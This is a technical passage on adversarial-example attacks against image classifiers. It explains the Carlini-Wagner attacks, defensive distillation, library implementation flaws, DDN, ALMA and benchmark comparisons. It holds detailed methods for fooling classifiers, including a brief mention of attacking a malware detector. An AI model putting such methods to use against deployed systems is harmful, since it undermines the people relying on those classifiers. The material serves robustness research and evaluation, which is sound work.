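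The damage from rounding also depends on how close the perturbation is to the smallest that would succeed. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) ran an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack for only 100 gradient steps per ImageNet image in *Walking on the Edge*. It still succeeded every time after rounding, although its mean distance rose from 1.37 to 1.70. A run this short leaves the image further from the original than necessary, and probably further past the decision boundary.

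The total rounding error also grows with image size. If rounding errors are spread evenly between −1/510 and 1/510, their combined L2 length is about √(n/12)/255 for an image with n pixel values. This is 0.03 for an MNIST digit and 0.59 for an ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours. The best attack in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had a mean distance of 0.16 on ImageNet before rounding, well below that error. On MNIST its distance was 1.35, so rounding made almost no difference.

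Zhang and colleagues found that rounding during the attack helps because later steps can correct the rounding errors. With 100 steps on ImageNet, their attack had a mean distance of 1.43 when they rounded only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after every step. However, rounding can erase a step that changes every pixel by less than half a level, which wastes that iteration. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced the mean distance further, to 0.28.

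## The Carlini-Wagner attack, step by step

The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner combines the hinge on logits, the tanh substitution and the search for c. For an image x and a target class t, it looks for the w that minimises

‖x' − x‖² + c · max(u(x'), −κ), where x' = (tanh w + 1) / 2.

Here u is the target deficit. The constant κ sets how far t has to lead, and its default is 0.

### The procedure

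Carlini's released code works as follows:

1. Set c to 0.001.
2. Set w to the value that gives the original image, and clear Adam's running averages.
3. Compute the logits of x' and take one Adam step on the objective.
4. Success test: check whether t still has the highest logit after subtracting κ from it. If so, and if x' is the closest success of this round, record its distance.
5. Success test: if x' is also the closest success of any round, save the image.
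6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the round has taken 10,000 steps.
7. Success test: if the round had a success, make c the new upper limit. If not, make it the new lower limit. Move c to the midpoint of the two limits, or multiply it by 10 if no round has succeeded yet.
8. Go back to step 2 until nine rounds are complete, then return the saved image.

Adam uses the gradient of only the objective in step 3. The success tests determine which image to keep and which c to try next, and neither choice requires a derivative. With κ = 0, the test and the hinge can give different results only when t ties exactly with another class for the highest score. The hinge is then zero, but the code picks the tied class that comes first in its list, so the tie counts as a success only if that class is t.

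The code attacks many images at once, each with its own c. It sums their objectives, but each image's pixels affect only that image's terms, so the gradients stay separate.

An optional setting ends a round early if the objective has fallen by less than 0.01% over a tenth of the steps. This check does not use the success test, so it can end a round before the attack has reached class t. If all nine rounds fail, the code returns its initial placeholder, a uniform grey image, so users have to run the success test again on the result.

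Unlike this code, the attack described in the paper can also start from several random points to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. Each point is no further from the original than the closest successful adversarial example found so far.

### Asking for a confident misclassification

A positive κ lowers the minimum of the hinge from 0 to −κ, so the loss keeps decreasing until the logit of t exceeds the largest other logit by κ. The code uses max(u + κ, 0) instead of max(u, −κ), which adds the constant κ to the loss and so leaves the gradient unchanged.

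In the one-dimensional example, where u = 2.5 − 5δ and the box stops δ at 0.8, κ has this effect:

| κ | Closest δ with a lead of κ | Squared distance | Smallest c that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 2 | none | – | – |

No valid input gives t a lead of more than 1.5 logits, so every round fails with κ = 2, even though the attack finds many inputs that the model classifies as t.

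A lead of κ logits makes t at least e^κ times as probable as any other class, or about 485 million times as probable for κ = 20. Since κ is measured in logits, the same value can be hard to meet on one network and trivial on another.

Carlini and Wagner wanted high-confidence examples for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an example on one model and uses it against another. An image that barely crosses the first model's boundary may not cross the second's. They trained two MNIST models, each on half the training data, and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that transferred rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second model was a defensively distilled network, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

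A transfer attack needs no gradients from the defended model, so it can expose a defence that works by blocking them. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended that anyone proposing a defence check that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended model fail to transfer to the defended one.

### The L0 version

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack never differentiates it. Instead, it runs the L2 attack repeatedly and allows fewer pixels to change each time. After each success, it finds the pixels that contributed least to the attack, restores their original values, and keeps them fixed. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels, the L0 attack returns the last successful adversarial example. The set of changed pixels is minimal but may not be the smallest possible, since removing pixels in a different order might have left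 fewer.

An earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and greedily adds the most useful ones.

As the paper describes it, the attack multiplies each pixel's change δᵢ by gᵢ, the gradient of the loss at the adversarial image, and removes the pixel with the smallest product. Read literally, this rule removes the most useful pixel, because a change that lowers the loss has a negative product. Carlini (2016) corrects the sign problem in *l0_attack.py* by using absolute values.

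Once t is strictly ahead, the hinge's gradient is zero and cannot be used to rank pixels. The code uses the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance, so in this case the ranking depends mostly on how far each pixel has moved. According to the paper, ranking by the size of the change alone leaves 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

Removing one pixel at a time would be slow, so the code can fix several per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels (nine if 784 have changed, three if 100 have). Each round starts from the previous solution and the previous c, which is doubled after each failure. The success test has a larger role than in the L2 attack because it ends each descent at the first success and also determines when to stop removing pixels.

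### The L-infinity version

To stop descent from swinging between two pixels, Carlini and Wagner replace the L-infinity distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The paper omits the absolute value, but without it the penalty would ignore pixels that get darker.

Suppose two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49. The L-infinity distance has a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so a step can shrink the first while the second grows past it. A penalty that sums the amount by which each change exceeds τ = 0.45 has a slope of 1 for both, so a step reduces them together.

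The threshold τ starts at 1. If every change ends up below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. The attack needs about 17 reductions to reach 0.16, the mean distance the paper reports for random targets on MNIST.

With κ = 0, this objective is zero exactly when the attack succeeds and no change exceeds τ. Each round is therefore a fixed-budget problem with budget τ, and the attack approaches the minimum norm by lowering τ between rounds.

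### Differences from the L-BFGS attack

| | L-BFGS attack | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy towards t | hinge on the target deficit |
| Box constraint | limits built into the solver | tanh substitution |
| Solver | L-BFGS-B | Adam |
| Constant | on the distance | on the loss |
| Search for the constant | line search, for example by bisection | multiply by 10 until a success, then bisect |

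The paper's results tables omit the L-BFGS attack, so they do not show how much closer the newer attack gets overall. In a later retrospective, Carlini wrote that several components, including the tanh substitution, each gave "something like a 5% improvement", and that plain gradient descent without them would have been good enough. The attack was slow, and its many parts made it hard to understand.

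That assessment fits the tanh substitution, since projection did equally well on MNIST. But it understates the importance of the choice of loss, which determined whether the attack worked at all on some networks.

### The original results

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. All three versions of their attack succeeded on every image. The mean distances for random targets were:

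| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, Carlini-Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L0, Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, JSMA on logits | 56 | 58 | did not run |
| L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity, iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 |

The iterative gradient sign method takes repeated small steps of equal size in every pixel. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it searches over pairs of pixel values, about 2³⁶ of them per step. The L2 baseline was DeepFool, an untargeted attack, whose mean distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.85, compared with 0.17 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on the easiest target.

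The MNIST figure of 1.76 is about half the 3.47 in the paper's comparison of seven losses, which is for the same loss and also uses random targets. The paper does not explain the gap, but the figures in that comparison may be squared distances, since 1.76² is about 3.1. If so, the differences between the losses are smaller than they look, and cross-entropy was perhaps 12% to 14% worse than the hinge instead of 25% to 29%.

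Two of the paper's claims are slightly stronger than its tables support. It says its attacks found closer examples for every distance and dataset, but iterative gradient sign found closer ones on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. It also says the L-infinity attack can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes a pixel by 0.004, which matches the mean for untargeted attacks, but random targets needed 0.006 on average and the least likely class needed 0.01.

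The L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none needed more than a few minutes per image.

### Why defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks

Defensive distillation trains a network, then trains a copy on its outputs. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. To produce confident probabilities at T = 100, the copy has to learn logits about 100 times larger than usual. After training, it skips the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

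Without the division, such large logits saturate softmax. If a class's logit is more than about 103 below the largest one, its probability is below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores it as zero. The derivative of a softmax probability is proportional to the probability itself, so it becomes zero too. The L-BFGS attack then had no gradient to follow and stopped.

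This failure occurs only because of rounding, since cross-entropy towards t keeps its gradient in exact arithmetic. A program that computes log pₜ directly from the logits would also keep the gradient, but one that computes pₜ first loses it. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner used the hinge on logits as the loss, and they note that dividing the logits by T would also have restored the gradient.

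The hinge never passes through softmax, so distillation only makes its gradient larger, and the search for c compensates for that.

However, the version of JSMA that uses logits also failed. It gives equal weight to a pixel's effects on all the other classes, so it rejects a pixel that raises the logit of t by 10 and that of a class with almost no chance of being predicted by 15. Larger logits magnify such irrelevant effects. The hinge depends only on the logits of t and its strongest rival.

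The single-step version of the gradient sign method kept failing even after division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

For random targets, the L2 attack had these mean distances:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner write that distillation added "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the distance their attack needed, although the distance remained very small. In the original evaluation of the defence, JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But when Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST models at temperatures from 1 to 100, they found a correlation of only −0.05 between temperature and the distance their attack needed.

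### One name, several implementations

Software libraries offer attacks under the same name that do very different amounts of work:

| | Values of c | Steps for each c | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's L2 code | 9, starting at 0.001 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark | 5, starting at 0.01 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Torchattacks | 1, fixed at c = 1 | 50 | 50 |

Users can change these defaults. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark also rescales the squared distance when pixel values do not run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, images with values from 0 to 255 would have squared distances 65,025 times larger, and the usual values of c would be far too small.

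Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, omits the search for c to save time. Its default of 50 steps can be too few for any value of c. Each Adam step is roughly as long as the learning rate, here 0.01, so w can change by only about 0.5. In the one-dimensional example, moving from x' = 0.2 to the closest success at 0.7 requires a change of 1.1 in w. The default run would stop near 0.4 and return the original image. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) gives an example with 100 steps, which would still stop slightly short of 0.7.

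The Torchattacks code departs from Carlini's in three other ways that can weaken a targeted attack:

- Its success test ignores κ. It saves the closest image that gets the label t, so it usually returns one that has only just crossed the boundary, even if the user asked for high confidence.
- It replaces a negative target logit with zero. If t has a logit of −3 and its rival has 10, the loss is 10 instead of 13, and its gradient only lowers the rival. If every logit is negative, the loss is zero even when the attack has failed. Carlini's code reads the target logit correctly.
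- It doesn't rescale pixels before converting them to tanh space, so pixels at exactly 0 or 1, such as the background of an MNIST digit, never move.

The toolbox by Nicolae and colleagues replaces Adam with gradient descent and searches for a good step size by halving or doubling it. Its interface can return the gradient of one chosen class's logit at a time, so an attack can compute the hinge's gradient in two backward passes, one for the strongest rival and one for t, and subtract the second from the first. The result is the same as differentiating the deficit in one pass. But the program must then check separately whether the hinge is still active, so the yes-or-no test explicitly turns the gradient on or off.

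### A network that needs a different loss

Even a faithful implementation can fail if the logits have poor gradients. Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, studied networks with a "tropical" last layer, which earlier work had found to resist the Carlini-Wagner attack. The layer stores a reference point for each class and predicts the class whose point is nearest to the image's features. It measures the distance between features z and a reference point r as

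maxᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ) − minᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ).

This distance depends on only two features at a time, so the gradient of the hinge, which compares two such distances, involves at most four. Suppose the two largest differences are 5.0 and 4.9. A step that lowers the first to 4.7 may raise the second to 5.2, which leaves the maximum higher than before. The next step reverses this, and the attack oscillates. Grindstaff and colleagues attribute the problem to the maxima and minima inside the layer, not to the hinge's maximum over classes, because that maximum covers only a few values.

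Their remedy is the one Carlini and Wagner used for the L-infinity distance. They replace each maximum with a sum over all values above a threshold, treat each minimum similarly, and shrink the threshold during the run. They tested it in untargeted attacks on MNIST, with two base networks:

| | Standard attack | Modified attack | Standard, ten random starts | Modified, ten random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
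| LeNet5, tropical layer | 61% | 72% | 73% | 98% |
| Modified LeNet5, tropical layer | 42% | 63% | 59% | 87% |
| Either network, ordinary layer | 97% | – | 100% | – |

The two changes together closed nearly all the gap for LeNet5, so most of its apparent robustness came from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed. For the other network, 13% of attacks still failed, which could reflect either real robustness or further gradient problems.

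Unlike the original hinge, the modified loss can be zero or below even when the attack has not succeeded, because a sum over several values can rank two classes differently from the layer's true distances. The attack therefore has to check the classifier's actual prediction to determine whether it succeeded.

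## Using the success test to mask, stop and steer a gradient attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack can recover from a bad penalty weight by running again on the same image with a different weight. Some attackers instead train a neural network to produce adversarial inputs. Training takes a lot of computation, but each new attack then takes a single pass through the network. The training objective still balances a classification loss against image quality, and one constant sets that balance for every input. Raising the constant to help inputs on which the attack fails also pushes the successful ones further into the target class.

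### Masking the loss when all inputs share one weight

Two inputs are enough to show the problem. The first is the one-dimensional example, where the target deficit is 2.5 − 5δ and the closest success is at δ = 0.5. The second has a deficit of 1 − 5δ, so its closest success is at δ = 0.2. With the squared distance and two-class cross-entropy, the minima are:

| Loss and shared weight | First input | Second input |
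|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, c = 0.16 | 0.29 (fails) | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy, c = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Cross-entropy, c = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Masked cross-entropy, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first input needs c = 0.4 and the second needs c = 0.16, so no shared weight suits both. On real images the best weights can differ by a factor of thousands. The last row multiplies each input's loss by its failure indicator, which switches that loss off once the input succeeds. Any c above 0.4 then works for both.

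In this example, each perturbation can change independently. In a trained network, all inputs depend on the same parameters, so an update that helps a failing input can push a successful one back across the boundary. The mask then turns that input's loss back on.

Tsai's digit generator used such a mask. The generator has no original image from which to measure a distance penalty, so it relies on a second network, which learns to tell generated digits from real ones, to make its output look realistic. Digits drawn as "1" or "7" and aimed at the class "2" kept their shape when the mask was used, but otherwise grew spots at the top and bottom of the stroke that made them look more like a 2. The evidence is a set of sample images. Tsai did not measure how far or how often the digits drifted, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

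The mask also does not help with inputs that never succeed. An MNIST classifier trained to resist attacks assigned the target label to 64% of the generated digits. The best gradient attack on the public leaderboard for that classifier reached 10%, but it could change each pixel by at most 0.3, and Tsai concedes that the comparison is not quite fair.

Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, trained a generator without a mask. It takes a real image and any target class and outputs an altered image. The objective was plain cross-entropy towards the target plus a constant times the L2 distance. The constant was 100 for ImageNet and 800 for CIFAR-10, regardless of the image or target. In versions trained for a single target, the attack succeeded on more than 98% of images in both datasets.

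These success rates are weak evidence about overshooting, because Han and colleagues rescaled every perturbation to the same length before testing it. That length amounts to a typical change of 10 levels out of 255 in every pixel value. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, this is an L2 distance of about 15, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 0.96 on ImageNet. With a budget this large, a mask would probably make little difference.

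Masking could even hurt transfer between networks. Adversarial images that the generator built against one CIFAR-10 network, VGG16, also fooled another, ResNet32, 89% of the time. Attacks that transfer usually benefit from a confident misclassification, and a masked loss does not reward extra confidence once the attack succeeds. Masking therefore makes most sense when the image has to keep its original appearance and the attack targets only one known model.

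### Stopping at the first success

An attack on a single image can limit overshooting without a distance term by taking small steps that lower the classification loss and stopping when the success test is positive. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds this stopping rule to projected gradient descent. At each step, it moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's gradient. The step size grows linearly over 100 steps, and the steps add up to 8 levels out of 255. After each step, the attack rounds a copy of the image to whole levels and, once the changes are large enough to survive rounding, tests whether the copy succeeds.

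If the step size is proportional to the step number, a pixel that always moves in the same direction has changed by half a level at step 25, which rounds to one level, and by one and a half levels at step 44, which rounds to two. This fits the untargeted results on ResNet-50, where the attack stopped after 34 steps on average and changed no pixel by more than one level.

Li and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on ResNet-50, with a budget of 2 levels:

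| | Mean steps | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, no early stop | 100 | 2.44 |
| Growing steps, no early stop | 100 | 1.75 |
| Equal steps, early stop | 9.9 | 1.60 |
| Growing steps, early stop | 56.3 | 0.86 |

All four versions succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. Early stopping alone shortened the perturbation by about a third and cut the number of steps by 90%. With early stopping and a budget of 8 levels, the mean distance was 0.89 with growing steps and 1.03 with shrinking steps. This is the reverse of the usual advice in optimisation, but it makes sense because an attack that stops at its first success can overshoot by only one step, so it benefits from small steps before it succeeds.

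In targeted attacks on the least likely class, the method succeeded on all 1,000 images at a mean distance of 1.42, compared with 1.93 for the best of four competing attacks. None of the four was designed to minimise the L2 distance, so the comparison does not show how much the early stop adds to the distance.

If an attack moves in a poor direction and stops at its first success, it can return a larger perturbation than necessary, however small its steps. Suppose an image has two pixels and the attack succeeds when the target deficit, 1 − 4δ₁ − δ₂, reaches zero. An attack that changes both pixels equally first succeeds when each change reaches 0.2, an L2 distance of 0.283. The closest success has changes of 0.235 and 0.059, a distance of 0.243. Stopping at the first success therefore gives a perturbation 17% longer than necessary. An attack that continues can reduce the change to the second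 pixel and increase the change to the first.

### Keeping the best result

An attack that keeps running after it succeeds may end on a failed example, so it has to save successful examples as it finds them. *Indicators of Attack Failure* identifies four widely used libraries whose code for projected gradient descent did not save them: CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

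The fault matters most when the gradients are erratic and the attack keeps crossing the boundary. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its outputs jump as the input changes. In a repeat of its original evaluation, the attack found and then discarded a success on 23% of images. The figure was 33% for a defence that transforms images at random, and 12% for an attack on a Windows malware detector. A corrected evaluation reduced k-winners-take-all's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%. That evaluation also averaged gradients over random noise and ran for longer, so keeping the successes it found explains only part of the drop.

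A fixed-budget attack can keep the successful input with the lowest loss, since every input within the budget is acceptable, but a minimum-norm attack should keep the one closest to the original input.

### Steering the radius with Decoupled Direction and Norm

The success test can also control the size of the perturbation throughout the run. In Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, the gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation. The success test determines its length, called the radius. A targeted attack repeats these steps:

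1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy towards t at the current image, and divide it by its own length.
2. Move the perturbation a distance α in the opposite direction.
3. Reduce the radius by 5% if the current image succeeds, and increase it by 5% if it fails.
4. Rescale the perturbation so that its length equals the radius.
5. Clamp the pixels to their valid range and round them to 256 levels.

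After a fixed number of steps, the attack returns the successful example closest to the original input. The radius starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. The objective contains no distance term, so there is no penalty weight to search for.

In the one-dimensional example, ignoring rounding, the original image fails and the radius grows to 1.05. The box limits the change to 0.8, which succeeds. The radius then shrinks by 5% per step, reaching 0.512 at step 15, which still succeeds, and 0.486 at step 16, which fails. After that, it alternates between success and failure. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successes move closer to the boundary, reaching 0.5007 at step 33. The earlier penalty run with c = 0.25 took 40 steps to reach 0.503 and needed a well-chosen c.

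With more than one pixel, the gradient step also changes the perturbation's direction. In the two-pixel example, early stopping would halt at changes of 0.2 and 0.2. From there, a step of length 0.1 against the gradient gives changes of 0.297 and 0.224. The starting image was a success, so the radius shrinks from 0.283 to 0.269, and rescaling to that radius gives changes of 0.214 and 0.162. The new image is closer to the original but still succeeds because a larger share of the change is now in the pixel with the larger effect. At the closest success, the step and the perturbation point in the same direction, so the step no longer changes that direction.

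DDN needs a loss that still has a nonzero gradient after the attack succeeds. A hinge with its floor at zero would be flat there, so normalizing the gradient would divide zero by zero. Cross-entropy keeps decreasing after success, which causes overshooting in a penalty objective but does no harm in DDN because rescaling sets the perturbation's length. Normalizing the gradient also removes the large changes in its size during a run.

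The 5% figure comes from the rounding. The smallest change to an image is one level in one pixel value, a distance of 1/255. For the attack to reach that distance after rounding, the radius must be able to fall from 1 to 1.5/255, or about 0.006, and 100 reductions of 5% achieve almost exactly that.

### The original comparison with Carlini-Wagner

In 2018 the Carlini-Wagner attack was the standard for small L2 perturbations. Rony and colleagues compared it with DDN in targeted attacks on every wrong class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 100 random classes for ImageNet. The mean L2 distances were:

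| | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all targets | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10, all targets | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 0.391 | 0.417 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet, all targets | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, hardest target | 2.22 | 1.71 | 1.22 |

Both attacks succeeded every time, except that DDN with 100 steps missed a few ImageNet targets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, DDN with 100 steps came within 7% of an attack with a budget of 90,000 steps. DDN's advantage on ImageNet is less certain because the Carlini-Wagner figures were taken from its original paper rather than rerun on the same images.

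The Carlini-Wagner attack did badly when it also had only 100 steps, even with settings tuned for each dataset. Against the hardest MNIST target, it succeeded on 32% of images with one fixed weight c, and on 70% when it tried four values of c, which left only 25 steps for each, too few to make good use of any of them.

In untargeted attacks, DDN with 1,000 steps had a mean distance of 1.42 on MNIST, slightly worse than Carlini-Wagner's 1.40. DDN did better on CIFAR-10 (0.148 versus 0.154) and ImageNet (0.36 versus 0.47). With 100 steps, DDN attacked the ImageNet images in about ten minutes, while Carlini-Wagner took 35 hours.

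### Adjusting the weight by the size of the violation

DDN changes the radius by 5% whether the attack missed narrowly or by a wide margin. It also relies on rescaling, which is simple for L2 but not for every distance. Augmented-Lagrangian attacks keep a penalty weight and adjust it during the run according to how far the attack is from success. A standard version minimises

D + μu + ½ρu²,

where D is the distance term, u is the target deficit, μ is the adjustable weight (the "multiplier") and ρ is a second constant. If u falls below −μ/ρ, the formula uses −μ/ρ in its place, so the last two terms become flat, as in a hinge. After each minimisation, μ increases by ρu. It therefore rises after a failure, falls after an overshoot and stays the same at the boundary.

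With the squared distance, ρ = 1 and μ starting at 0, the one-dimensional example gives:

| Round | μ | δ | Remaining deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4630 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.1852 | 0.4973 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.1989 | 0.4998 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.1999 | 0.49998 | 0.0001 |

The first round uses the squared hinge with a weight of 0.5. Later rounds get closer to the boundary while ρ stays at 1 and μ approaches 0.2, the smallest weight that works for the ordinary hinge. A squared hinge on its own would need an ever larger weight to do this. The result still approaches the boundary from the failing side, so an attacker has to aim for a deficit slightly below zero.

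Minimising fully before every multiplier update is slow, so ALMA, a 2021 attack by Rony and colleagues, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step. It also uses a steeper penalty function and replaces the deficit with a scale-free ratio of logits. With μ = ρ = 1, a violation of 0.5 would raise the multiplier to 2.1, and a success with a margin of 0.5 would lower it to 0.44. Such jumps made the optimisation unstable, so ALMA averages the old and new values, giving the old one a weight of 90% in runs of 1,000 steps. On one MNIST digit, averaging reduced the length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

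ALMA still uses the yes-or-no test to help decide, every 10 steps, whether to multiply ρ by 1.2. The learning rate stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. The attack returns the successful example closest to the original input.

In untargeted tests, ALMA with 1,000 steps matched or beat both older attacks on median L2 distance:

| | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | ALMA |
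|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

These are geometric means over three models per dataset, and Carlini-Wagner used more than 67,000 steps. Its reported success rate of 40% on MNIST is a geometric mean over four models. The attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one of them, which could account for the low average, since three rates of 100% and one of 3% would give 42%.

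ALMA can also use distances that have no convenient projection, such as LPIPS, which compares images by their features inside a neural network. On CIFAR-10, a Carlini-Wagner-style penalty attack found smaller LPIPS distances than ALMA did, but it needed over six times as many steps. On ImageNet, ALMA found smaller LPIPS distances than the penalty attack.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) applies the augmented Lagrangian to universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same δ to every input. All inputs share one solution, as with a trained generator, but each training input has its own multiplier. An input on which δ does not yet fool the model therefore gets more weight without increasing the weight on the others.

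The data are two-class tables of loan applications, network traffic and sensor readings. An attacked record must also satisfy rules about how its features relate. Each rule also has a multiplier for each input. The multipliers change with the size of the violation, while the factors corresponding to ρ grow only after a yes-or-no test finds that the attack has failed or broken a rule. The algorithm aims for a classifier score about 0.0001 past the boundary and returns the perturbation that fooled the most training inputs without breaking a rule.

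On unseen network traffic from medical devices, the perturbation succeeded on 75% of records, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. On loan applications it succeeded on only 2.9%, and the earlier methods on none. The method also ran at least 45 times faster. Nishad and colleagues also tested a version that attacks one record at a time. It beat a genetic algorithm on all five datasets when both had small budgets. With a larger budget, the genetic algorithm won on loan applications, by 69% to 57%.

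### How the attacks compare under one budget

Every comparison so far comes from the inventors of one of the attacks. The 2025 version of AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks under common conditions. Each implementation can make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. When the budget runs out, the benchmark returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient so that the attack cannot progress further. It also records the closest success itself, so an attack's poor record-keeping does not lower its score.

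The optimality score compares an attack with the best result from the whole pool on each image. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the pool fools the model on every image. An attack's credit on an image is ε₀ minus the distance it finds, or zero if that distance exceeds ε₀ or the attack fails. The score is the attack's total credit divided by the pool's. Suppose the pool finds distances of 0.2 and 0.4 on two images, so ε₀ = 0.4 and its credits are 0.2 and 0. An attack that finds 0.3 and 0.5 has credits of 0.1 and 0, so its score is 50%. Its score would be the same if it had failed on the second image.

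The leading attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over five models, were σ-zero for L0 (98.4%), the primal-dual attack PDPGD for L1 (93.2%), DDN and APGD for L2 (both 92.9%), and targeted APGD for L-infinity (97.6%). DDN also led for L2 on ImageNet. Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its original size does not set the step length. None of the leading attacks uses a fixed step size.

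The L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models show where the Carlini-Wagner attack falls. The last two columns give the best and worst of its five implementations on each model:

| Model | DDN | ALMA | Carlini-Wagner, best | Carlini-Wagner, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 65.3% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 82.8% | 60.3% | 44.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 98.0% | 62.5% | 95.2% | 44.8% |
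| k-winners-take-all | 83.2% | 37.6% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6% | 98.4% | 95.5% | 68.8% |

A good implementation of Carlini-Wagner was within 5 points of DDN on every model except the one with a certified defence. The best single implementation averaged about 82% over the five models, and the worst, from Torchattacks, about 65%. ALMA did very well on two models but averaged only 76%, with its weakest result on k-winners-take-all. That model's outputs jump as the input changes, so the size of the violation may be a poor guide, while DDN checks only whether the attack succeeded. Cinà and colleagues did not test this explanation.

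The L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner was among the five worst L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox it scored 62.5% and succeeded on 86% of images. A likely cause is the small budget of a thousand steps. The original version would have to reduce its threshold about 40 times to reach typical CIFAR-10 distances, which would leave about 25 steps for each reduction.

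The budget also affects the L2 scores. Carlini-Wagner normally takes about 90 times as many steps as the benchmark allows, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both the search for c and each run. The scores therefore measure how the attack performs within that budget, not the smallest perturbations it can find.

AttackBench also ran only untargeted attacks. Any misclassification could count as a success, even for targeted APGD, which tries several classes in turn. The best untargeted attack may not be the best one for reaching a chosen class. For example, in the 2018 comparison by Rony and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the full Carlini-Wagner attack needed perturbations 4% longer than DDN's in the untargeted setting, but about 2% shorter when the attacker chose the class.

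## Attacks that work without the model's gradients

Most of the attacks described so far run backpropagation through the classifier, which requires its weights. A company that offers a classifier online usually keeps the weights private, so an outside attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Each exchange counts as one query.

An attack can lack a useful gradient for two reasons. The success indicator's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so even an attacker with the model's weights cannot use it. The model's logits do have a useful gradient, but an attacker without access to the model's internals cannot compute it by backpropagation. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (Hogan and Kailkhura, 2018) mentions both obstacles: its attacker cannot obtain the gradient, and its loss is a discontinuous indicator function. With decision trees, even full access does not help,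 because the output is constant between thresholds.

An attacker without gradients can still compare values of the objective, including the indicator term. In the one-dimensional example, gradient descent failed to minimize δ² + 1[attack fails]. An attacker who instead tries every δ from −0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05 finds the lowest value, 0.25, at δ = 0.5 after 21 queries. The indicator causes no trouble because this search doesn't use slopes. But a grid with 21 levels for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points, so attackers need a search that uses far fewer queries.

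### When the model returns class scores

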